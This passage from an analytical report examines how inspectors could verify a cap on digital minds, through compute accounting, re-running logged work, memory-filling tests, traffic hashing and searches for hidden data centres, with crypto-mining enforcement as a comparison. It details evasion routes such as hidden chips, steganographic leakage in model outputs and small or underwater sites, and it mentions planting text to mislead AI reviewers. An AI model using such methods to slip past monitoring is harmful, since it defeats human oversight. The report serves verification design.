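Even a good account may establish the total only to within 2%, which would leave room for hidden work on 200 of the 10,000 chips. Judged by speed alone, those chips could run 200 minds on Hanson's figure. Their combined 16 terabytes of fast memory would hold about 1,060 instances of V3, but only an eighth of one mind if all of Hanson's 125 terabytes per mind had to fit there.

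A country with a hundred such data centres would have 20,000 unexplained chips, twice the 10,000 in the earlier example of a cap meant to protect wages. If the cap is meant to protect individual minds, inspectors would have to account for the machine to within one chip in 10,000, or 0.01%.

Taking more measurements reduces random errors but not errors shared by every chip. If each chip's meter is off by 1% at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total for 10,000 chips is off by only about 0.01%. But if inspectors have assumed the wrong utilisation, every chip's figure is wrong in the same direction, and extra readings won't reveal the error.

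The gap is much larger if the operator knows a more efficient method than the inspectors do. Suppose that 10,000 licensed minds need one chip each by every published method, but the operator finds a way to run them on a third of the chips. Then 6,667 chips are free for hidden work, though the licensed minds still appear to need all 10,000. A threefold gain is within Epoch AI's range for one year of progress in training language models, so inspectors who used last year's figures could be wrong by far more than 2%.

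Inspectors can narrow this gap by asking for intermediate results as well as final ones. An operator using a shortcut that skips some steps cannot supply the results of those steps without doing the work. This won't help if the operator's new method goes through the same steps with less waste.

### Re-running declared work

To check that the declared work happened, inspectors can repeat some of it. Researchers proposed this for AI training in 2021 under the name "proof-of-learning", and Shavit built it into his plan. The operator keeps a log of the inputs, software and random numbers used, along with snapshots of the program's state. Inspectors pick segments at random, rerun them from the snapshots on computers they trust, and compare the results with the log.

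Inspectors don't need to repeat much of the recorded work. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. This holds however large the machine is.

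Inspectors can re-run only the work that the operator has logged, so an operator who truthfully logs 10,000 minds and runs 200 more would pass every check. Re-running is useful mainly because it makes it harder for an operator to fill spare hours in the time budget with invented work. Even then, an operator might declare the same work twice or pad a program with calculations that have no effect on its output. Baker and colleagues think padding would be harder to catch.

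Digital minds would raise problems that AI training does not. Re-running a minute of a mind's life means running the mind for another minute. Inspectors who made 3,000 one-minute checks would create 50 hours of extra experience, and a mind that had been in pain during one of those minutes would feel that pain again. A law would also have to specify whether inspectors' re-runs count towards the cap.

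The snapshots also create storage and security problems. Inspectors can usually repeat a language model's conversation from its saved text and the random numbers, and Baker and colleagues estimate that storing such data adds around 0.01% to the cost of processing it. An emulated brain changes as it runs, so inspectors would need its full state at the start of each segment. By Hanson's figure, one snapshot of each of 10,000 minds would take up 1.25 million terabytes. Each snapshot would also be a stored copy of a mind, so it would need guarding.

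A re-run could also expose everything a mind thought during the segment. Cankaya would keep the data inside the operator's building, on three small, isolated clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. The clusters would release a verdict only if they agreed on it. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof might eventually replace the clusters. It lets an operator prove that a program produced a certain result without revealing the data. The method is still slow. One system took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100, the chip before the H100, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya thinks that this may be good enough for a small sample.

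### When honest work does not repeat

These checks assume that a computer gives the same answer when it repeats a calculation, but AI chips often don't. They round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and a graphics chip adds numbers in whatever order its parallel parts finish. Some models also route a request differently depending on which other requests arrive with it. If 1% of honest segments failed to repeat, 3,000 checks would produce about 30 false alarms.

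*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six causes of this variation when a finished model runs and proposes a fix for each. For example, operators can record the random numbers they used and which requests they processed together, and they can use whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Hardware faults are rare. The higher of two published estimates is about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours, so 10,000 devices would produce two or three a year. Cankaya argues that operators could keep their normal arithmetic if they recorded the type of chip, the exact model, how they divided the work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests handled together, which is the only one of these that changes while the model runs.

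Simulated brains might be harder to repeat exactly. In many models of neural networks, a tiny difference in the timing of one spike grows until the whole pattern of activity changes. Unless the operator had made the whole simulation fully repeatable, inspectors could compare only short segments, each restarted from a saved state.

Inspectors can't tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from cheating or a technical fault. Cankaya points out that if they treat every mismatch as cheating, false accusations will wreck the agreement, but if they routinely accept technical faults as an excuse, a cheat can always claim one. He wants both sides to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on the steps that follow a mismatch, with each step revealing a little more of the operator's data.

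### Filling the memory

Inspectors can test directly for spare memory by filling the machine's declared capacity with random data, which it cannot compress. They then ask for the contents of randomly chosen addresses and time the replies. If the operator has kept part of the memory for something else, the machine will have to fetch some of the data from elsewhere, which delays the reply. A chip's server can read its own main memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds.

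According to Cankaya, filling the fast memory of a group of racks should take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives should take hours. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and apparently left about 110 terabytes unwiped, in spare areas of the drives that ordinary software can't reach. Inspectors could avoid this problem by banning drives from the racks. Cankaya adds that nobody has yet shown that a timer on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

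Erasing everything would disrupt the licensed minds, because the operator would have to pause them, copy them out and load them again afterwards. This would take hours for a 125-terabyte brain on a single fast drive. A less disruptive check would leave the paused minds in place and fill only the rest of the memory. Inspectors would ask for random pieces of both the filler and the minds, and compare the pieces of the minds with a record taken at the start of the pause.

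Passing the test shows only that no other mind was in memory at the time. A few minutes later the operator could load V3's 671 gigabytes from a fast drive and start again, so inspectors would have to return often and without warning. Repeated wiping does more damage to a secret training run, which has to carry its progress from week to week, than to a hidden mind, which would lose only its experiences since it was last saved.

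### Recording the traffic

Inspectors could record everything that enters and leaves a machine instead of looking inside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick any hash and require the operator to produce the data behind it, inside a secure facility, and show that the declared work explains it. The optical fibre splits in two, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors.

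The device also removes ways to hide messages in the traffic's timing and labelling. The team expects it to be cheap to build from existing parts but has so far tested only a slow software simulation.

The AI's answers could still carry hidden messages, because inspectors who tolerate small mismatches in a re-run also tolerate small deliberate changes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. For 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making re-runs match exactly would prevent most of this, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software for it that reportedly slows its model very little.

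According to the paper, recording this traffic would only stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre. It would not directly stop the work itself, and inspectors would still need a separate check on how much computing took place.

*AI 2040* goes further and proposes removing the fast links between racks, because training a large model normally requires constant exchanges between them. An instance of V3 needs about nine H100s, which fit in one rack, so it would run as before. A brain emulation that needed 1,600 H100s would fill 50 racks. If its 10^11 neurons each fired once a second and each spike took four bytes to transmit, every rack would have to send about 8 gigabytes a second. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack, the emulation would run about 800 times slower than a living brain. The limit would slow licensed emulations as much as hidden ones, so it would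 suit only data centres licensed solely for AI models.

### Minds that never leave

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explains why AI verification can tolerate small leaks. A data centre is very hard to seal completely, since signals can escape through power cables, cooling pipes or radio waves. But trained models are so large that smuggling out one with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years. If inspectors keep leaks down to a few kilobits a second, a cheat who trained a model in secret couldn't get it out in time for it to matter.

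This reasoning doesn't apply to a cap on minds, because a hidden mind breaks the cap, and may suffer, even if no signal ever gets out.

Traffic records would be more useful against hidden workers, because their work has to reach a customer. But that work can take very little data. People speak about 150 words a minute, or roughly 120 bits a second as plain text, so a leak of 5 kilobits a second could carry the words of about 40 minds talking at once. The AI's answers have far more leftover room. At 0.1 bits per token, 10,000 busy chips would have room for about 2 megabits a second, or the speech of more than 16,000 minds. Inspectors would need much tighter limits to detect hidden workers than to detect a stolen model.

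### Minds inside authorised programs

An operator could also pass all these checks while running a hidden mind, if the mind is part of a declared program. Suppose a drug company has permission to simulate brain tissue, and the simulation is large and detailed enough to be a person. The power use would match the declared program, rerun segments would match the originals, and the memory and traffic would contain only what the program should produce. The inspectors would know exactly what the machine computed, but they would still have to decide whether that computation was a mind.

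The same question arises with ordinary AI services. If a licensed model spends months playing a character that has its own memories and plans, some philosophers who have tried to count AI minds would count the character separately from the model. The operator's N would then be in dispute before anyone looks for k.

AI verification has a simpler version of this problem, because inspectors must tell training apart from ordinary use, and both from non-AI work. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at the program's structure, since training repeatedly measures the program's errors and adjusts its parameters to reduce them. For other work, inspectors could examine the code or the way data moves between chips, or require the operator to use ordinary processors instead. Chips could also sign a certificate for every program they run, but attackers have repeatedly broken the security features this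 would depend on.

Nobody knows of a comparable shape that all minds share. There is also little hope of a general test, because a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. Cankaya therefore separates the mechanical task of checking that a program is on an approved list from the task of deciding what belongs on the list, which takes judgement. He suggests that AI systems could help with the judging by reading the records inside the secure room and returning a verdict, though an operator might plant text in the records to mislead them.

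Inspectors could at least ignore programs too small to contain a mind. If the smallest system that anyone would count as a mind needs 671 gigabytes of memory, as V3 does, a payroll program that uses two gigabytes cannot contain one. Inspectors would have to lower the threshold as minds came to need less memory, and they would still have to examine many large simulations, games and AI services.

An approved list would also limit what data centres could be used for. Cloud companies rent chips to thousands of customers who write their own programs and change them daily, and no inspector could approve every version. A government might instead reserve certain data centres for approved programs and allow chips elsewhere to be rented only in groups too small to hold a mind. That would be feasible for emulated brains that need 1,600 chips each, but for an AI mind that fits on nine chips, the limit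 would stop customers from renting the machines that many companies already use to run language models.

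## Finding undeclared sites by heat, power and buildings

Inspectors can check the work of a data centre only if they know where it is. An operator running unlicensed minds at a hidden site would still need space for the computers, electricity and cooling. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site with 10,000 H100s has to shed about 10 megawatts day and night. Cooling it with air that warms by 10°C would take about 830 cubic metres of air per second. Cooling it by evaporating water would use up to about 350 tonnes of water a day.

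AI chips produce this heat in a small space. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a modern rack of 72 chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Operators cool these racks with liquid and release the heat outdoors through cooling towers, which evaporate water, or air-cooled chillers, which are large refrigeration units with fans on top. Satellites can photograph both. Epoch AI concludes that a project with gigawatt data centres would be very hard to keep secret, but a site big enough to break a cap on minds could be thousands of times smaller.

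### What open satellite images show

Researchers at Epoch AI recognise AI data centres from above by a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate how much power a site uses by counting and measuring the fans on its cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They expect about 80% of their estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

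That margin is also a problem at declared sites. If an operator declares 100 megawatts and the estimate based on the fans goes as high as 140, inspectors outside the fence cannot tell whether the building holds another 40,000 H100s.

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or a building permit, and then uses images to find the exact place. It seldom finds a site by scanning images alone. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. They would not have such leads for an undeclared site.

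The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly concludes that, for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, satellite images are good for following construction but poor for finding unknown data centres, because a finished hall can look like any other large building. The images are most useful for testing claims. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, the available permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered plane in April 2025 showed 35.

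By 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 78%. That is well above the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported earlier in the year. But the catalogue consists mostly of very large sites. It lists 96, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, or about 157 megawatts each on average. Epoch AI's researchers warn that they may miss sites below 100 megawatts, and that some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of AI chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

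### How small a site can be

The visible signs of a site start to disappear at around 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of four sizes and ask what would distinguish each from its neighbours.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Companies generally install large, ground-mounted cooling towers only for loads above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers would fit in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look odd.

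Manufacturers' standard designs for a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 megawatt, use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices also have. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its outdoor units look like the packaged air conditioners that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

The table also shows how many minds each site could hold, assuming 80 gigabytes of fast memory per H100-equivalent and, for the AI instances, the sixteen-chip groups described earlier.

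| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Buildings that look similar | AI instances like DeepSeek's V3 | Hanson's minds, if all 125 TB must fit in fast memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | very large cooling plant | few | 530,000 | about 60 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chiller plant | much larger commercial buildings, some factories | 53,000 | 6 |
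| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 5,300 | less than one |
| 100 | 100 kW | ordinary air-conditioning units | shops and small offices | about 500 | less than one |

A site too small to recognise is also too small to run a mind at full speed on H100s, if a mind needs as much memory as Hanson assumed. But an inconspicuous container could hold 500 minds if an AI system like V3 counts as one.

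The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, and a program that recognises half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

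Koopmanschap and Barten assume in their estimates that nobody is trying to hide a site. They think that if somebody is, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

These are limits on power, so more efficient chips make hiding easier. At the faster rate of improvement assumed earlier, the power needed to run the same minds would fall from 10 megawatts to about 1 megawatt within five years, and the site would resemble a supermarket rather than a building with conspicuous cooling towers.

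### Thermal images

A thermal camera measures surface temperature, so it might reveal a computing site in an ordinary-looking building. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider thermal imaging particularly promising because the heat from computing equipment is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart add that a data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run constantly.

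Small heat sources are hard to see from orbit. The thermal camera on the Landsat 8 satellite averages the temperature over squares 100 metres wide. Spread over one such square, 100 kilowatts is 10 watts per square metre, or about 1% of the strength of midday sunlight. Ten megawatts over the same square would match midday sunlight, but most of that heat leaves as warm air or water vapour, which drifts away without heating the ground much.

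Newer satellites capture far more detail. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026. Its 3.5-metre resolution is fine enough to separate a single container from the building next to it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests future research to test such images on working data centres. Even with better resolution, a bakery or a cold store could be mistaken for a data centre because it is also warm all night, so an inspector would still have to find out what was under a warm roof.

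Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from the side, but they need permission to fly over the country, and a state with something to hide can refuse it.

### Electricity records and false alarms

An inspector with access to a power company's records could look for customers whose electricity use barely changes between day and night. Most shops and offices use much less after closing time. Computers that run minds around the clock use power steadily, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories with continuous production.

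A hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts would be one customer among millions in the United States alone. Suppose inspectors examine a million such customers, ten of whom are hiding minds, using a test that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. The test would flag nine hidden sites and about 10,000 honest customers, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged customers would be hiding minds. At the IAEA's rate of nearly 3,000 field verifications a year, inspectors would need more than three years to visit every flagged customer once.

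A second test with the same error rates would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and keep eight of the nine real sites, if its errors were independent of the first test's. Satellite images and electricity records are probably not fully independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as if they were. A cold store has large chillers that give it a steady load, so both tests are likely to flag it. If half of the 10,000 flagged businesses had similar cooling equipment, the images would still leave 5,000 places to visit.

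The search is much easier at 10 megawatts. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size, though they warned that this was probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also use that much power continuously. If there were 5,000 such customers, a test that was wrong 1% of the time would wrongly flag about 50, and inspectors could visit those 50 in a few weeks.

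Inspectors can get electricity records only if the power company cooperates, which a government could forbid, and the records leave out any electricity a site generates for itself. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors on its ships and submarines, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so some states could power a large site without the public grid. They calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them.

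For that reason, they recommend that inspectors concentrate on tracking chips rather than looking for secret buildings. They have in mind a state that trains one large model across many small sites, which would have to be linked. Separate AI minds would not need those links, since each can run on its own group of chips.

### Under water and under ground

The sea removes heat so well that companies have begun to put computers in it. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates two capsules about 35 metres down off Hainan. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a state could train a leading AI model this way and whether anyone would notice. Their hypothetical site has 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 capsules, draws 150 to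 200 megawatts and covers 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

A thermal satellite would probably miss it. The rise in the water's temperature is roughly

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × h)

where P is the heat released, c is the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree (about 4 million joules), v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the site across the current and h is the depth of water that the heat mixes into. With 200 megawatts, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the rise to 0.3 degrees. The sea's surface temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and coastal currents usually flow faster. In nearly still water, such as a lake, Teague and colleagues calculate a rise of about 0.7 to 2.4 degrees for a 150-megawatt site. Thermal images could therefore help inspectors rule out lakes and sheltered inlets, but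 not open coast.

Sound carries further than heat. The transformers that supply the capsules hum at twice the frequency of the mains, 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up the hum from about 5 to 20 kilometres away, so it would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. The same formula gives a range of only about 1 to 3 kilometres for a 10-megawatt site. The microphone would also pick up ships, wind farms and pumping stations, which hum at the same frequencies.

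A vehicle with sonar could image the seabed and show what was making the noise. Teague and colleagues think a treaty would have to allow this explicitly, because sonar is easy to notice and a wary coastal state would object.

Construction is much easier to detect. Perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards in the world can build the pressure-resistant hulls, and satellites already watch many large yards. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables on this scale. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transmitter. Monitoring construction doesn't help find a site that a state finished before inspections began.

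Maintenance would also bring ships back to the site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, which is very hard inside a sealed capsule. Ship visits would be a weaker clue if the site ran AI minds, because one fault can stop a training run that uses every chip but would stop only the minds on the affected machines. Failures may also be rare, since fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's capsule failed in two years. An emulated brain spread across 1,600 chips would be more like the training run, because one fault could stop the whole emulation.

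Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site less likely than one in a mine or an ordinary industrial building. A site in a mine or industrial building may be easier to detect once it is running, but preparing it doesn't require special ships that inspectors could watch for. Lorry deliveries are routine at industrial buildings, as is digging at mines.

An underground site still has to release its heat. Rock conducts heat so slowly that after a month the warmth would have spread only about 3 metres into the tunnel walls, so nearly all of it must leave through an opening, in air or water. Inspectors who suspected a particular mountain could look for those openings, or use instruments that detect the vibration of fans and compressors through the ground. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that these instruments have to be near the site, which makes them useful for confirming a suspicion but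 not for searching a country.

### Suppliers and witnesses

Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors use suppliers' public statements and private records to look for undeclared sites. In the United States, data centre developers usually need an air quality permit for backup diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and size.

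Wasil and colleagues would also use customs and bank records to look for undeclared sites. The US State Department already checks some arms exports before and after shipment to confirm that the buyer is real and keeps the goods. American banks must report suspicious transactions, and in the early 2010s one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than 100 million dollars.

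Money is a good clue only for large sites. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data centre costs about 38 billion dollars per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that price, a 10-megawatt site costs 380 million dollars, which is difficult to spend unnoticed. A 100-kilowatt site costs less than 4 million dollars, and a bank would not find it strange for a mid-sized company to spend that much on computers.

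The number of people who know about a site shrinks in the same way. About 3,000 people were working on OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. If each person who knew about an illegal site independently had a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 95% with 3,000 people and 0.5% with five. A large reward might raise those odds. Wasil and colleagues cite an American financial regulator that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch shared 83 million dollars.

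A determined government could stop its employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. That would work at declared sites, where inspectors know whom to ask. At undeclared sites, inspectors would have to wait for somebody to come forward, as they did before most of the nuclear discoveries. A captive mind would know more than any other witness, but the operator controls all its connections to the outside world.

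### Challenge inspections

If any of these clues pointed to a site, inspectors would want to make a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place the state has not declared. Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such inspections, but they treat the inspections as a check on monitored facilities and do not assess how well they would find hidden ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another government is a serious step, and a failed search embarrasses the accuser. Inspectors of digital minds could not search so rarely if their only lead was a list of 5,000 suspicious electricity customers. They would need routine visits that accused nobody, like the IAEA's complementary access, and the legal power to enter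 thousands of private businesses.

Inspectors would also have to get in quickly. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the accused state can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Uranium dust would survive such a delay, but a computer's working memory loses its contents when the power is cut, and the building cools within hours.

Inspectors could still find the hardware if nobody had moved it. An operator could hardly remove 310 racks, with their pipes and cables, from a 10-megawatt site in four days without drawing attention, but one lorry can take away a container of computers. The most lasting evidence would be old meter readings and archived satellite images, which are kept outside the site and which the operator cannot erase. Inspectors might use these to establish that something on the site had used 100 kilowatts day and night for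 a year, but not that it was running minds.

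## The hunt for illegal cryptocurrency miners

Several states have already searched for hidden computers that mine cryptocurrency. Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers day and night, because the network pays new coins to whoever finds a number that fits its current rule. Like hidden computers running digital minds, a secret mine draws power steadily, ships no visible product, and can fit in a house.

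China banned mining in 2021, and Malaysia pursues miners who steal electricity. Iran licenses some miners and hunts for unlicensed ones, so its system is the most like a cap on digital minds of the three.

### China

Miners usually join a pool, a company that combines the guesses of many customers and divides the coins among them. Their machines stay connected to the pool's servers, so the pool sees each customer's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and roughly where it is. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance built an index based on these addresses. According to their methodology page, a few pools added up their customers' computing power by country and shared only the totals. The sample covered 32% to 38% of the network, and the researchers extrapolated to the rest.

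China ordered miners to stop in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's index put the country's share of world Bitcoin mining at zero for July and August, and Mathis's *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (October 2021) reported that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining there. But the index's next update, in the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), put China's share at 22.29% in September 2021, second only to the United States, and at 21.11% in January 2022.

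The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners rebuilt so much in one month, because finding or building hidden premises takes time. They think it more likely that many miners never stopped, but sent their traffic through foreign relay services while the ban was new and went back to local ones as they grew more confident. The reported zero was therefore probably false, and it came when miners had the strongest reason to hide.

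The index has other weaknesses. It located 3.06% of world mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, though the researchers knew of no significant mines in either country. The pools in the sample had mostly been based in China, which may have skewed the sample. Relay services distorted one pool's figures for Zhejiang province so much that the researchers spread them across other provinces. Miners' financial incentives usually limit the error, because a distant relay delays their results and a late result may earn nothing.

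The index stops at January 2022. Later figures come from Hashrate Index, which belongs to Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that its analysts combine pool data with data on the trade in mining machines and the spread of the software that controls them. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 14.1% of the world's hashrate in late 2025. After a new crackdown in Xinjiang that December, the share fell to 11.7%, according to the trade site CCPress. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, gives 12.2% for the third quarter of 2026, or about 115 exahashes a second (an exahash is 10^18 guesses).

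If a typical machine uses 20 to 30 joules for every trillion guesses, 115 exahashes a second takes 2.3 to 3.5 gigawatts, the same power as 2.3 to 3.5 million H100s. Power companies could hardly overlook that much demand for five years, so officials probably tolerated some of the mines. The Cambridge researchers also point to miners who used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites.

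The Block reported in 2021 that network addresses and electricity use were the two signs most likely to expose a miner. F2Pool, a large mining pool, stopped accepting customers who connected from inside China. It is hard to say how much enforcement achieved. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) showed that China's share of Bitcoin mining was already falling sharply before the crackdown. More recently, a halving of the Bitcoin price has made miners everywhere switch off old machines. Between March and June 2026, mining fell by about 4% in China and about 8% in the United States, where it is legal.

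### Malaysia

Malaysia has published the most detailed figures. Malay Mail (2025) reports that between 2020 and August 2025 the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally to mine, and estimated its losses at 4.57 billion ringgit, more than a billion US dollars. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports the results of the police campaign, and ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) gives the exact count as 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids up to May 2026. That is about 25 machines per raid and one arrest for every five raids.

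Unpaid electricity was the main clue. The electricity company puts a meter on the transformer that supplies a neighbourhood and compares its reading with the total of the customers' meters. If the transformer delivers 500 kilowatts, the customers' meters add up to 430, and the cables normally waste 20, somebody is taking 50 kilowatts without paying. The same calculation gives the material unaccounted for in a nuclear plant, but it works better for electricity because nobody can store much of it between readings.

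Free Malaysia Today's *5,133 kes curi elektrik sejak 2021, kerugian cecah RM41 juta* (2026) reports that Peninsular Malaysia had 5.56 million smart meters by the end of 2025. It also reports only 5,133 cases of electricity theft since 2021, with losses of 41 million ringgit, less than a hundredth of the other total. The minister was answering a question about thefts that the transformer and smart meters had detected, so the smaller figure may leave out mines that the company found by other means.

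Once a neighbourhood looks suspicious, inspectors still have to find the building. Drones look for unexpected heat over rows of shops and abandoned houses, and police on the ground carry sensors that detect irregular power use, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). Some neighbours complained about strange birdsong, and officers discovered that miners were playing recordings to cover the noise of the machines. Eng says in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* that the company also keeps a database of suspected premises with their owners and tenants.

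A case from July 2026 shows how small a mine can be. Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) describes raids on three houses and a shop-house in Johor, based on intelligence gathered by police and the electricity company. The miners had run the machines for about a month and had bypassed the electricity meters. At about 3 kilowatts a machine, each building drew about 50 kilowatts on average. With that much power, H100s could run about 250 instances of a model like DeepSeek's V3.

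Finding a mine in a month seems unusually quick. Each Johor machine used about 950 ringgit of unpaid electricity a month, so the 25 machines found in an average raid would cost the company about 24,000 ringgit a month. The losses reported up to August 2025 average about 330,000 ringgit per building. At the Johor rate, an average mine would have run for about 14 months before anyone found it, though a few very large mines could have raised the average loss.

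No official seems to have published an estimate of undetected mines, but two figures allow a rough guess. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports a loss that, at the Johor rate, would pay to run about 60,000 machines all year. Philpot puts Malaysian mining at about 6 exahashes a second, which also takes about 60,000 machines if each makes 100 trillion guesses a second. The match is partly luck, since Philpot's estimate includes lawful miners. Police have seized about 17,000 machines a year, so they may be removing a little over a quarter of the running machines each year.

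### Iran

Iran's subsidised electricity makes cryptocurrency mining attractive, and its grid has frequent power cuts. An official at the grid company Tavanir said inspectors had found 19,500 unlicensed machines in one Iranian year and more than 22,000 in part of the next, according to Kayhan's *بازگشت برق ۲۲۰ هزار خانوار به شبکه با کشف ۲۲ هزار ماینر*. The inspectors had identified more than 3,000 sites, including a house with 41 machines.

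The company also estimated that unlicensed miners were drawing more than 2,000 megawatts. Demand between one and six in the morning had grown by more than 10%, and officials blamed hidden miners for much of that. Night-time demand would include miners who pay for their electricity as well as those who steal it, but it only shows that a steady load exists somewhere on the grid, and inspectors still have to find the address.

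Iran relies heavily on informers to find illegal miners. The maximum reward for reporting a site rose from 200 million to 300 million tomans, a few thousand dollars, with another 1.5 million for each machine. The government was still promoting rewards in June 2026, according to *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026). After inspectors found 110 machines in a commercial building in Tehran, the electricity company stressed the value of smart monitoring and reports from citizens, according to ILNA's *کشف و ضبط مرکز غیرمجاز استخراج رمز ارز*. The inspectors also found a Starlink satellite terminal, which lets miners connect without leaving a trace in the records of Iranian internet companies.

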